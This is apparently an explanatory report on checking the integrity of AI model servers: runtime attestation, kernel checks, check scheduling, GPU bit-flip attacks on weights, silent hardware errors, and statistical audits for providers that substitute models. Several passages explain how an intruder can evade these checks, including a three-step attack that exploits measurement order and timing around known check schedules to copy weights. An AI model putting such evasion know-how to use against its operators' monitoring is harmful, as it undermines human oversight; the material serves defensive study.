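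IMA also misses changes to a program after the kernel has loaded it, because the hash covers the file on disk and the processor runs a copy in memory. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program can alter that copy without changing the file.

One remedy is to hash the memory while the program runs. Ciravegna, Bravi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Run-Time Enclave Measurement in the Keystone Framework* for Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors. Keystone normally hashes a protected program only when it loads. Their version also hashes the program's non-writable memory pages at run time, because these hold code and constants that should not change. They report 57.5 percent less measurement overhead per execution than with load-time methods. The work targets small connected devices, and the team chose an open processor because outsiders can hardly modify the firmware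 of commercial TEEs. A cloud customer could not add the same check to Intel's or AMD's hardware without the manufacturer's help.

Hashing works poorly for writable memory because a running program legitimately changes the values there all the time, so a verifier has no fixed value to compare against. Spina and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes the variable that marks a user as an administrator. They place such attacks outside their framework's scope because the attacker changes no code and starts no new program. On a model server, an attacker might similarly change a variable to turn off a filter.

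Some researchers instead record the path a program takes through its code and compare it with the permitted paths. This can reveal an attacker who redirects a program without altering its code. Ciravegna and colleagues rejected the approach because even fairly small programs have a huge number of possible paths, and some versions need special hardware.

### Checking the kernel

IMA is part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch it off. Thomas and colleagues confirmed this in a test. The kernel therefore needs checking too, but a single hash of its memory is not enough because much of that memory changes constantly.

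The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) examines the kernel's loaded code and tests whether certain relationships in its data still hold. For example, it checks the system call table, which lists the addresses of the code that handles requests from programs, such as a request to open a file. A rootkit, malware that hides in the kernel, can replace the address for opening files with the address of its own code, so that every program that opens a file runs the attacker's code first. LKIM looks for such redirections. Its designers could not predict which flaw would let an attacker in, but an attacker who wants to stay in control has to change something that affects what the kernel does later, and there are relatively few places to do that.

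Simpler tools hash the system call table and compare the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. Spina and colleagues warn that an attacker can evade both checks by using the kernel's debugging features to attach code to kernel functions. A tool can find these attachments only if it also lists them and compares them with the expected ones.

LKIM misses a rootkit that the attacker removes before the next check. The current version also depends on the kernel it is checking, because it reads kernel memory through eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. A rootkit written to evade LKIM could therefore supply false data. Older versions avoided this by reading the kernel's memory from a separate virtual machine, but they relied on Xen, virtualisation software that people now rarely use to run Linux.

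Thomas and colleagues have suggested but not built a version that restores the separation with AMD's SEV-SNP, which divides a protected virtual machine into four privilege levels. In that version, LKIM could read the kernel's memory but not change it, and the kernel could not access LKIM's memory.

### A test of the combined system

Thomas and colleagues combined these tools on a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs in turn receive each message, rewrite its headers, decide whether it may leave, and send it on. No message should skip a stage. The machine also runs SELinux, a Linux security module whose rules limit what each process can do, even one started by an administrator. The system is not an AI service, and some of its design would be hard to copy in one.

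The attacker in their model can log in as an administrator, replace files, send malicious messages and reboot the machine into a state of his choice. He can also corrupt the running kernel and quickly restore it. But the model assumes that he cannot change the hardware or firmware, wait for an attestation to begin and then corrupt the system before it ends, or tailor his attack to known weaknesses in the attestation system, such as LKIM's reliance on the kernel.

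The team reduced their reasoning to five maxims, which in plain words are:

1. Restrict how programs can interact, so that the property in question depends on a few parts that someone can measure.
2. Re-measure any long-running service that handles untrusted input, or replace it with short-lived processes.
3. Do not make attestation depend on a secret that a brief break-in could reveal.
4. Make sure the evidence shows that it came from intact attestation software on a properly booted machine.
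5. Measure each component before the components that depend on it.

The second maxim is hard to apply to AI. The email system starts new processes for each message, so a malicious message can corrupt only the processes that handle it. An inference server cannot reload 100 gigabytes of weights for every prompt, so it keeps running while it takes input from strangers, and following the maxim means re-measuring its memory. Thomas and colleagues describe re-measurement as delicate work that has to start from the particular program's source code, and they did it only for the kernel.

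The team could not fully follow the third maxim either. Linux has no standard way for the TPM to identify which process is requesting a signature, so they protected the signing key with a secret that only the signing program was supposed to read. An attacker who briefly controlled the kernel could copy the secret and later use it to get the TPM to sign false evidence. They recommend changes to Linux that would make the secret unnecessary.

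The fifth maxim matters because an attacker can exploit the wrong order. Suppose he has already corrupted the kernel and wants to replace the filter's rules with ones that let secrets out. If the attestation software hashes the rules first and checks the kernel later, he can proceed as follows:

1. He leaves the approved rules in place while the software hashes them.
2. He swaps in his own rules.
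3. He restores the kernel before LKIM examines it.

Both measurements pass, but the filter now uses the attacker's rules. Running LKIM first is better because the attacker then has to restore the kernel before LKIM checks it and corrupt it again before the software hashes the rules. Restoring a kernel can be quick, but corrupting one takes skill and time, and this order leaves him only a short gap to do it.

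In the tests, the team loaded a malicious kernel module, and LKIM's next run detected it. The team also replaced each of the email programs, and the attestation detected every replacement that they left in place. IMA could stop the altered programs from starting. However, the module came from a ready-made test kit, so this test is little evidence that LKIM would detect rootkits that try to hide from it. The team did not try to forge signed evidence.

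Besides the tests, they ran a formal analysis, in which software searched for every way an attacker could corrupt and repair parts of the system between measurements. It found successful attacks when the attacker could corrupt anything at any time, but none once the team had added all the restrictions in their model. The analysis assumes that an intact measuring tool always detects a corrupt target, so it supports the order of the checks but doesn't show that LKIM or any other tool can detect a particular attack.

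Attestation slowed the computer only slightly. In ten minutes, the computer processed 84,060 requests without attestation and 82,956 with attestation every 15 seconds, a reduction of 1.3 percent. With attestation every 60 seconds, the reduction was 0.9 percent. A web server slowed by about 2 percent at the 15-second interval, based on the request rates in the results table, although the table lists the reduction as 0.7 percent.

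Each attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05. If one began every 15 seconds, attestation would be running more than a third of the time. These results come from a four-core desktop, and a server busy supplying data to several GPUs might slow down by a different amount.

### MITRE's framework

Spina and colleagues try to turn such methods into a common design for protected machines in the cloud, including AI servers. Their framework, a public review draft (version 0.9.6, May 2026), comes from two companies and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The framework divides the evidence into three layers.

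| Layer | What it checks | When | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | A genuine TEE with approved firmware | Mainly at boot | PASS or FAIL |
| Image | Approved software, containers and model files | At boot and when containers start or stop | PASS or FAIL |
| Runtime | An unaltered kernel and expected program behaviour | Every 60 seconds by default | PASS, ALERT or FAIL |

When the verdicts are combined, a FAIL in any layer makes the overall result FAIL, and the machine loses its trusted status. An ALERT with no FAIL leaves access in place but notifies the organisation that relies on the machine. ALERT exists mainly for behavioural sensors that are still learning what is normal. On a server with eight protected GPUs, each GPU produces its own report, and if the operator's policy requires GPU attestation, one failure fails the whole server.

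Layers that the operator has not switched on do not count toward the result, so a machine that checks only its platform can receive the same PASS as one that checks its kernel every minute. A PASS means little unless the reader knows which layers are active, and the framework requires the operator to disclose this.

The framework does not require repeated checks of the weights, even when every layer is active. The image layer verifies the weights as the server decrypts them, and hashes guardrail files as the server loads them. The runtime layer then monitors the kernel, the inference processes and their network connections, so it could report PASS every minute for weeks while someone altered the weights in GPU memory. Spina and colleagues note that manufacturers have not yet standardised the GPU data that would help monitor such activity.

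Keylime sends its logs to a verifier elsewhere. MITRE's framework instead puts the appraiser, the component that compares evidence with reference values, inside the protected boundary or next to it, so that only a signed verdict leaves the machine. Spina and colleagues give three reasons for this. The raw evidence includes details of memory and running programs that the operator may not want to expose. A kernel check can involve gigabytes of data, too much to send out every minute. Protected memory also makes it harder for the host to tamper with the appraisal.

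An outside party then has to trust that verdict, because it cannot repeat the comparison. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a misconfigured or altered appraiser could sign a false PASS, and they recommend measuring the appraiser's settings too. Their design allows the appraiser to run in a container beside the model server. If the two share a kernel, an attacker who controls that kernel could also interfere with the appraiser. Thomas and colleagues found the same circular dependence in LKIM. A second option, running the appraiser at a higher privilege level than the kernel, avoids that dependence.

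After a FAIL, the framework recommends withdrawing the machine's keys and deploying a replacement instead of repairing the old one. A model server that has already decrypted its weights could keep using them until somebody shuts it down, so Spina and colleagues are too optimistic for this case when they write that the failed workload "effectively becomes inert" without its keys.

The draft, which was open for public comment until 31 August 2026, contains no test results. Its planned future work includes an open-source reference implementation, which would let others validate the design. The two companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to MITRE's project page, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, Fr0ntierX develops a platform for protected cloud computing, and Invary provides technology for checking kernels at runtime, which the framework's third layer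 requires. The study by Thomas and colleagues offers some experimental support but is not independent, because three of its authors also worked on the framework.

### How often to check

Suppose a server carries out an instantaneous check every 60 seconds, following the framework's default. An intruder breaks in at a random moment, stays for 15 seconds and leaves no trace. The check catches him only if it falls within those 15 seconds:

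probability of detection = 15 / 60 = 25 percent

An intruder who knows the schedule can start just after one check and leave well before the next, so the probability of catching him falls to zero. The schedule may not be hard to learn, because the framework requires the operator to publish the interval with the results so that others can judge how fresh the results are. An intruder on the machine may also be able to watch the checks run.

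Random timing removes this advantage, but the method matters. If the server picks one random moment in each minute and the intruder sees a check after ten seconds, he knows that he has the remaining 50 seconds to himself. The server can avoid this by drawing each waiting time from an exponential distribution, for which the time since the last check reveals nothing about the time until the next. With an average wait of 60 seconds, the probability of detection is

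1 − e^(−15/60) = 22 percent

This is slightly less than the 25 percent that a regular schedule gives against an intruder who arrives at random, but it stays at 22 percent even if the intruder knows how the system works and has seen every previous check.

| Average interval | Regular checks, random intrusion | Regular checks, known schedule | Exponential waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 25% | 0% | 22% |
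| 30 seconds | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Shorter intervals help except against an intruder who knows a regular schedule, who still has plenty of time between checks 30 seconds apart. A regular schedule is certain to catch him only when the interval is shorter than his visit. Random checks can always miss him, but he risks being caught each time he returns. Over ten separate visits of 15 seconds, random checks at an average interval of 60 seconds have a 92 percent chance of catching him at least once.

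The framework recommends letting the organisation that relies on the machine request an immediate check. It does not call for random timing, but requests made at unpredictable moments would have much the same effect.

Real checks are less effective than this calculation suggests because they take time. LKIM needs about five seconds, and an intruder who notices the check starting might restore the kernel before LKIM reads the part he changed. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they want to know that the machine is sound when a customer is about to use it, and they consider it infeasible to establish that it has always been sound. Monitoring for past intrusions is harder, and their results do not show that LKIM can do it.

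If an intruder runs an unapproved program that IMA's policy covers, IMA logs it, and the entry is still there at the next check even if the intruder left long before. Polling more often then leads to earlier discovery but doesn't change the probability of detection.

Early discovery matters because an intruder can do a lot of damage in a minute. With checks every 60 seconds, a rootkit that stays in place and that LKIM can recognise would be present for an average of 30 seconds, and at most 60, before the next check begins. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy 75 gigabytes in that minute. If the intruder blocked the reports, the framework would treat the silence as a FAIL, but it recommends first waiting for twice the normal interval, which is 120 seconds here. That is enough time to copy a 100-gigabyte model in full, unless a limit on outgoing traffic prevented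 it.

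## How are corrupted weights and faulty calculations found?

An inference server can load exactly the software and weights that its operator approved and still compute wrong answers. A memory cell can lose its charge and change one bit of a weight, or an attacker can flip bits deliberately. A defective processor can cause silent data corruption. The compiler can translate source code into machine instructions that don't do what the code specifies. The system that routes requests can send one to the wrong server.

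A start-up measurement cannot reveal any of these faults by itself. A hash taken at load misses a bit that flips in memory later, and no hash tests the processor's arithmetic. A compiler fault is present from the start, but the operator hashes the faulty program and publishes that hash as the reference value, so the comparison succeeds. A reproducible build doesn't help, because everyone who uses the same compiler gets the same faulty program. A misrouted request reaches a server that passes its own checks, and the error shows only if someone compares that server's configuration with the one the request needed.

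### What one bit can do

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent E and seven for the fraction F. For ordinary values, the number is

±2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For 0.5, E is 126 and F is 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping other bits in the same number has very different effects.

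| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the general rule. If we number the exponent bits from zero, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) when the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor when the bit was 1. For the top bit, the factor is 2^128. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 there, and nearly all weights are that small. (Between 1 and 2, the flip produces infinity or an invalid number instead.)

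The server multiplies each weight by an input and adds up thousands of these products. A weight of 10^38 dominates its sum, so the next layer of the model receives a meaningless value. A flip in the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by less than one percent and would probably go unnoticed.

### Flipping bits on purpose

Repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Engineers had known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a discrete GPU. The demonstration used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with its error correction switched off. The attacker has only an ordinary user's right to run programs on a GPU shared with the victim.

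The team found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on five image-recognition models that used another 16-bit format, FP16. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and each cut the models' average accuracy from 71.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent, about what random guessing among 1,000 categories would give. The other two were in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The team made 50 attempts with each bit on each model and reported the worst outcome, so the figures show what an attacker can achieve over repeated attempts rather than the effect of a typical flip.

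No flips appeared in tests of two other GPUs, the RTX 3080 and the A100. The A100, a data-centre GPU, has a different type of memory that corrects single flips by default, which could have hidden them.

The standard defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that the hardware stores with the data. On GPUs like the A6000, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of code. The hardware can correct one wrong bit in the group and detect two. If three or more are wrong, it may change a bit that was right and pass on bad data without an alarm. *GPUHammer* reports that ECC slows machine-learning tests by 3 to 10 percent and takes up about 6.5 percent of memory. That overhead is reasonable, and ECC would have stopped the 2025 attack.

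ECC no longer looks sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked four workstation GPUs with ECC off and obtained between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. When flips are that common, some fall into the same 16-byte group. In the small part of memory they tested on each GPU, they found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three.

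The team could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three GPUs did not offer the setting. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The team also showed that an ordinary user could still gain higher privileges on the machine with ECC on. This matters for attestation because an attacker who becomes the administrator can attack the monitoring software as well as the weights.

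All four GPUs use GDDR6 memory, but the largest models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, so the results don't show that GPUs of that kind are vulnerable. NVIDIA's confidential mode also gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine, which removes the sharing that the 2025 attack needed. *GPUHammer* leaves attacks on that mode to future work.

### How often processors miscalculate

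Accidental faults are better documented. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, ten times the industry's upper target of 500. They estimate that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. The rate on individual computing platforms ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and the team regards these as minimum figures because its tests are incomplete. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate for its own hardware, about one device in a thousand.

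A defective chip may work correctly for weeks. Google's engineers inserted checks into thousands of training jobs and found that AI accelerators known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computation, or about one every 45 days. At the estimated defect rate, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have about 100 defective ones. If each erred at the median rate, together they would produce about two wrong outputs a day.

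ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, checked its model training continuously and found 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, which it traced to 13 faulty GPUs (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Meta counted six incidents in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, according to the reference page *Silent data corruption*. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 1.9 million at ByteDance. Such faults caused 1.4 percent of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Meta's run (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). Meta's lower rate may be due to better hardware or to more missed incidents.

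These defects are hard to catch because they can be intermittent. ByteDance trained the same small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. The team traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead. The error appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

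The incident counts come from training, where someone may notice a bad calculation because it can make the model's measured error jump. A server that answers requests doesn't produce this error measurement. Meta warns that one persistent fault in serving can affect thousands of users, and that the wrong results can get past rules meant to protect privacy.

### Checking the arithmetic

ECC protects data in memory, but it does not check whether the processor multiplied two numbers correctly. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that neither ECC nor the chips' temperature protection caught the GPUs' errors.

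Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a program can check such a product without repeating it. If C is the product of A and B, then

row sums of C = A × (row sums of B)

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, so the check passes. If a faulty processor had put 58 in place of 50, the second row of C would add up to 101 instead of 93, which would reveal the error. For matrices of 4,000 rows and columns, the product takes 64 billion multiplications, while the check takes 16 million, plus some additions.

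Model servers have an advantage here because their weights do not change. If B holds the weights, the server can compute B's row sums once, at load, and keep them. A bit that flips in the weights later changes C but not the saved sums, so the same check catches it. If the server recomputed the sums from the damaged weights each time, both sides of the check would contain the same error and match.

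Rounding makes the comparison harder. Bfloat16 has too few digits to represent 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. The two sides of the check add the same numbers in a different order, so a healthy GPU can fail an exact comparison. Allowing for some difference avoids false alarms but lets small errors through.

AEGIS, a system by Lei and colleagues, deals with this in two steps. It first computes the checksums at higher precision, which the GPU's matrix units already use internally. A mismatch only marks the calculation as suspect. Later, when a GPU is idle, AEGIS repeats the suspect calculation and compares the results bit by bit. The system slowed training by 0.86 percent on about 10,000 GPUs, and after ByteDance deployed it, other methods found only one incident that AEGIS had not. The second step might be harder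 to schedule on a model server, where idle time depends on when users send requests.

Some servers run quantized models, which store weights as small integers, so their matrix products involve no rounding. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a checker that uses exact integer arithmetic and so needs no allowance for rounding. The checker also reports the layer, row and column of each wrong value. An operator can compare each GPU's fault count with those of the rest of the fleet and remove any GPU that is getting worse. A fault in the checker itself can still raise a false alarm.

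Doing every calculation twice is simpler but roughly doubles the work. In tests on up to 32 GPUs, the training system *SpareTrain* reduces this overhead to between 3 and 14 percent by using idle time and calculations that training often repeats anyway. Serving a model does not normally involve those repeats, so full duplication would add far more overhead on a server.

Xia and colleagues repeat only the part of the calculation that determines which earlier words the model attends to. Faults in that part did the most lasting damage in training but barely changed the usual warning signs. The program compares 128-bit fingerprints of the two results instead of storing both in full. This check and two other safeguards together slowed the training of two small models by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

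Repeating a calculation during serving does not reveal a corrupted weight, because both runs use that weight and give the same wrong answer. The weights themselves therefore have to be checked as well.

### Testing the machine

Operators also test chips with calculations whose answers they already know. On one widely used Google platform, a few days of testing before a machine started work found 12 percent of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found another 29 percent, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49 percent, and checks inside the company's own software found the remaining 10 percent. Mitra and colleagues point out that a defect costs more the later it is found.

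Meta tests machines while they are down for maintenance, which covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. It also runs short tests alongside normal work, which cover the fleet in days. In an earlier account of faults in ordinary processors, Meta (2022) reported that the maintenance tests might take six months to find corruption, and that the short tests found 70 percent of it within 15 days. The remaining 30 percent needed the maintenance tests, so Meta recommends both.

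ByteDance's two studies seem to disagree about how well such tests work on GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that the manufacturer's diagnostic suite found about 70 percent of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues report that small synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent. The tests differ, and the GPUs in Zheng's study came from production, so they may have been unusually good at passing tests. Zheng's team instead reruns the exact training job and data that caused the failure, which works only after someone has noticed a problem.

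An operator can apply the same idea to a whole model server by sending a fixed test prompt, turning off random word choice, and comparing the answer with a saved one. Comparing the probabilities behind each word is more sensitive, because a small error may change them without changing the text. The test takes little compute and exercises everything between the request and the answer, including the compiled code.

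Test prompts are poor at finding intermittent faults. If they ran for one minute of every hour on an accelerator that makes one error in 1,092 hours, an error would occur during a test once every 65,520 hours on average, or about seven and a half years. Test prompts are better at finding a damaged weight, because it stays damaged. A weight of 10^38 would ruin almost any answer that used it, but a test could miss a smaller change, or damage in a part of the model that the test prompt does not use.

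### Hashing the weights in rotation

A server can check directly for damaged weights by rehashing them while it runs. Hashing the whole model at once would compete with users' requests, so the server can divide the weights into blocks, save a hash of each block when the model loads, and recheck a few blocks at a time. Spoczynski and Melara propose arranging the hashes by layer and component for this purpose. The server has to compute the saved hashes from the weights in GPU memory, because the loading software may have rearranged or converted them.

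If the server checks 1 percent of the blocks each minute, in rotation, it takes 100 minutes to check the whole model. It finds a bit that flipped at a random moment after 50 minutes on average, and after 100 at most. If the server answers 100 requests a minute, it could send out 5,000 answers computed with the damaged weight in those 50 minutes.

Faster rotation shortens the wait but uses more processor time. The figures in the table are based on a 100-gigabyte model and the slowest processor speed that Gan and Ghodsi measured, about three seconds per gigabyte.

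| Blocks checked each minute | Time to cover the model | Average wait | Hashing time per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 5% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

Hashing on the GPU would shorten these times, but it uses capacity that would otherwise serve requests.

The order of the checks matters too. If the server picked 1 percent of the blocks at random each minute, a given block would have a 37 percent chance of remaining unchecked after 100 minutes. A fixed rotation guarantees full coverage but helps an attacker who knows the order. Shuffling the order on each pass is a good compromise. It still covers the whole model every 100 minutes, although a block that comes first in one pass and last in the next goes nearly 200 minutes between checks.

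These checks catch even a flip in the lowest fraction bit, which a test prompt would miss. However, they miss an altered block if an attacker can also replace its saved hash, so the saved hashes and the program that compares them need the same protection as the rest of the measured software. If the program also adds the time of its last complete pass to the signed evidence, a customer can see how old the check is.

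### Three faults at Anthropic

None of these methods would have been certain to catch the faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In August 2025, users began to complain that answers had become worse, and late that month the company opened an investigation, which found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

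The first was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8 percent, went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a new version able to take in far longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon's.

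The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third was a compiler fault. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one at random from the most likely. On TPUs, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. This happened because the compiler ran parts of the calculation at different precision. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault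 in the approximate method. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, that method returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspects it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic published shares of affected requests only for the routing fault, so the total damage is unknown.

The servers would have passed start-up attestation in all three cases, provided the reference values matched the software and settings Anthropic had deployed. Nobody had tampered with the weights, and a checksum on matrix products would not cover the later step of picking a token. Attestation might have helped with the routing fault if each answer had come with signed evidence of the server's configuration and the customer's software had been set up to check it against the expected configuration.

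The company's own evaluations missed the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good final answer. Results also varied enough from run to run to hide a modest decline. The compiler fault was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

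Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the faulty settings and code. It switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and began testing for unexpected characters before deploying new software. It developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers that answer customers. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped engineers isolate the faults.

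## Can the answers themselves show which model produced them?

Attestation requires suitable hardware and a provider that agrees to share the evidence. Without both, a customer has only the text that the service returns. The provider also has a financial motive to substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that charges for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but runs the version with 70 billion, or a quantized copy that needs less GPU memory. A company might also reroute requests to another model when its servers are busy, without meaning to deceive anyone. In both cases the customer doesn't get the model it paid for, and a researcher who tests the service may publish results about the wrong model.

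Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5 percent of questions about size or precision got a reliable answer. A system prompt saying they were Meta's Llama misled most of them. In earlier work, classifiers trained on writing style told unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time. But when the team tried to tell four models from their quantized copies this way, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Exam-style benchmarks hardly separate a model from its quantized copy either. On one such test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8.

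### Comparing many answers at once

A server usually picks each word partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. A statistical test compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the version that later audits build on. Its test used 25 prompts, each a short Wikipedia excerpt for the model to continue. The service and the trusted copy each gave an average of ten answers per prompt, up to 50 tokens long.

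The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and averages the counts:

distance = (average match within the trusted set) + (average match within the service's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers match at 14, and a trusted answer matches one of the service's at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model with the same settings. To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the auditor draws 1,000 pairs of sets from the trusted copy and computes the distance for each pair. If the service's distance is larger than 95 percent of these, the auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same. This test has a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest provider.

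In simulations, the test detected quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text) with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. It was much worse at detecting when 16-bit weights replaced 32-bit ones. It detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. When applied to characters instead of tokens, the test always distinguished unrelated models, but it told Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75 percent of the time.

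Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The answers from one company's Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's are. The test cannot distinguish a dishonest substitution from a faulty setting. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that affect the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies audited, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no company saw the results before publication.

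The test does worse against a provider that mixes models. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a large model's answers with those of its quantized copy, the detection rate fell to about 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time even when every answer came from the quantized copy. Both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of 50 tokens, so the 77.4 percent median does not reliably predict how well the test will work on a particular model.

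False alarms are a problem too, because honest providers choose their own settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists the temperature (how much randomness goes into each word), repetition penalties and default system prompts, which companies usually leave undocumented. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference set-up may mistake a difference in any of these settings for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test meant to ignore such differences. The test flagged 78 percent of substitutions and only 8 percent of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61 percent of cases in which the same model used a different level of reasoning effort, so the claim that it singles out substitution is too strong.

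Customers don't have a closed model's weights, so they can't run a trusted copy and have to compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison for unofficial resellers. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on two sets of exam questions. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) examines the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display, since customers see little else.

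### Why a repeated prompt can give a different answer

A customer who has the weights may not be able to check the model by comparing texts directly, even with the temperature set to zero so that the server always picks the most likely token. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models and 100 prompts, the services' outputs never exactly matched those of their local copies.

Rounding explains much of this, because a total can change slightly with the order in which the GPU adds the numbers. The difference is usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

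The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits long sums into parts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies the varying load on the server as the main cause, rather than the unpredictable timing of the GPU's parallel calculations, which many engineers had blamed. The answer to one customer therefore depends on how many others are using the service. *Detent*, by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), found that changing only the load changed 33 of one server program's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems.

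Engineers can remove this effect by rewriting the GPU's kernels, the small programs that each perform a single operation such as multiplying matrices. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With such kernels, Qwen3-8B gave 1,000 identical answers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), using these kernels first reduced the server's output by about 61.5 percent, and the developers of the server program SGLang later cut the loss to about 34 percent.

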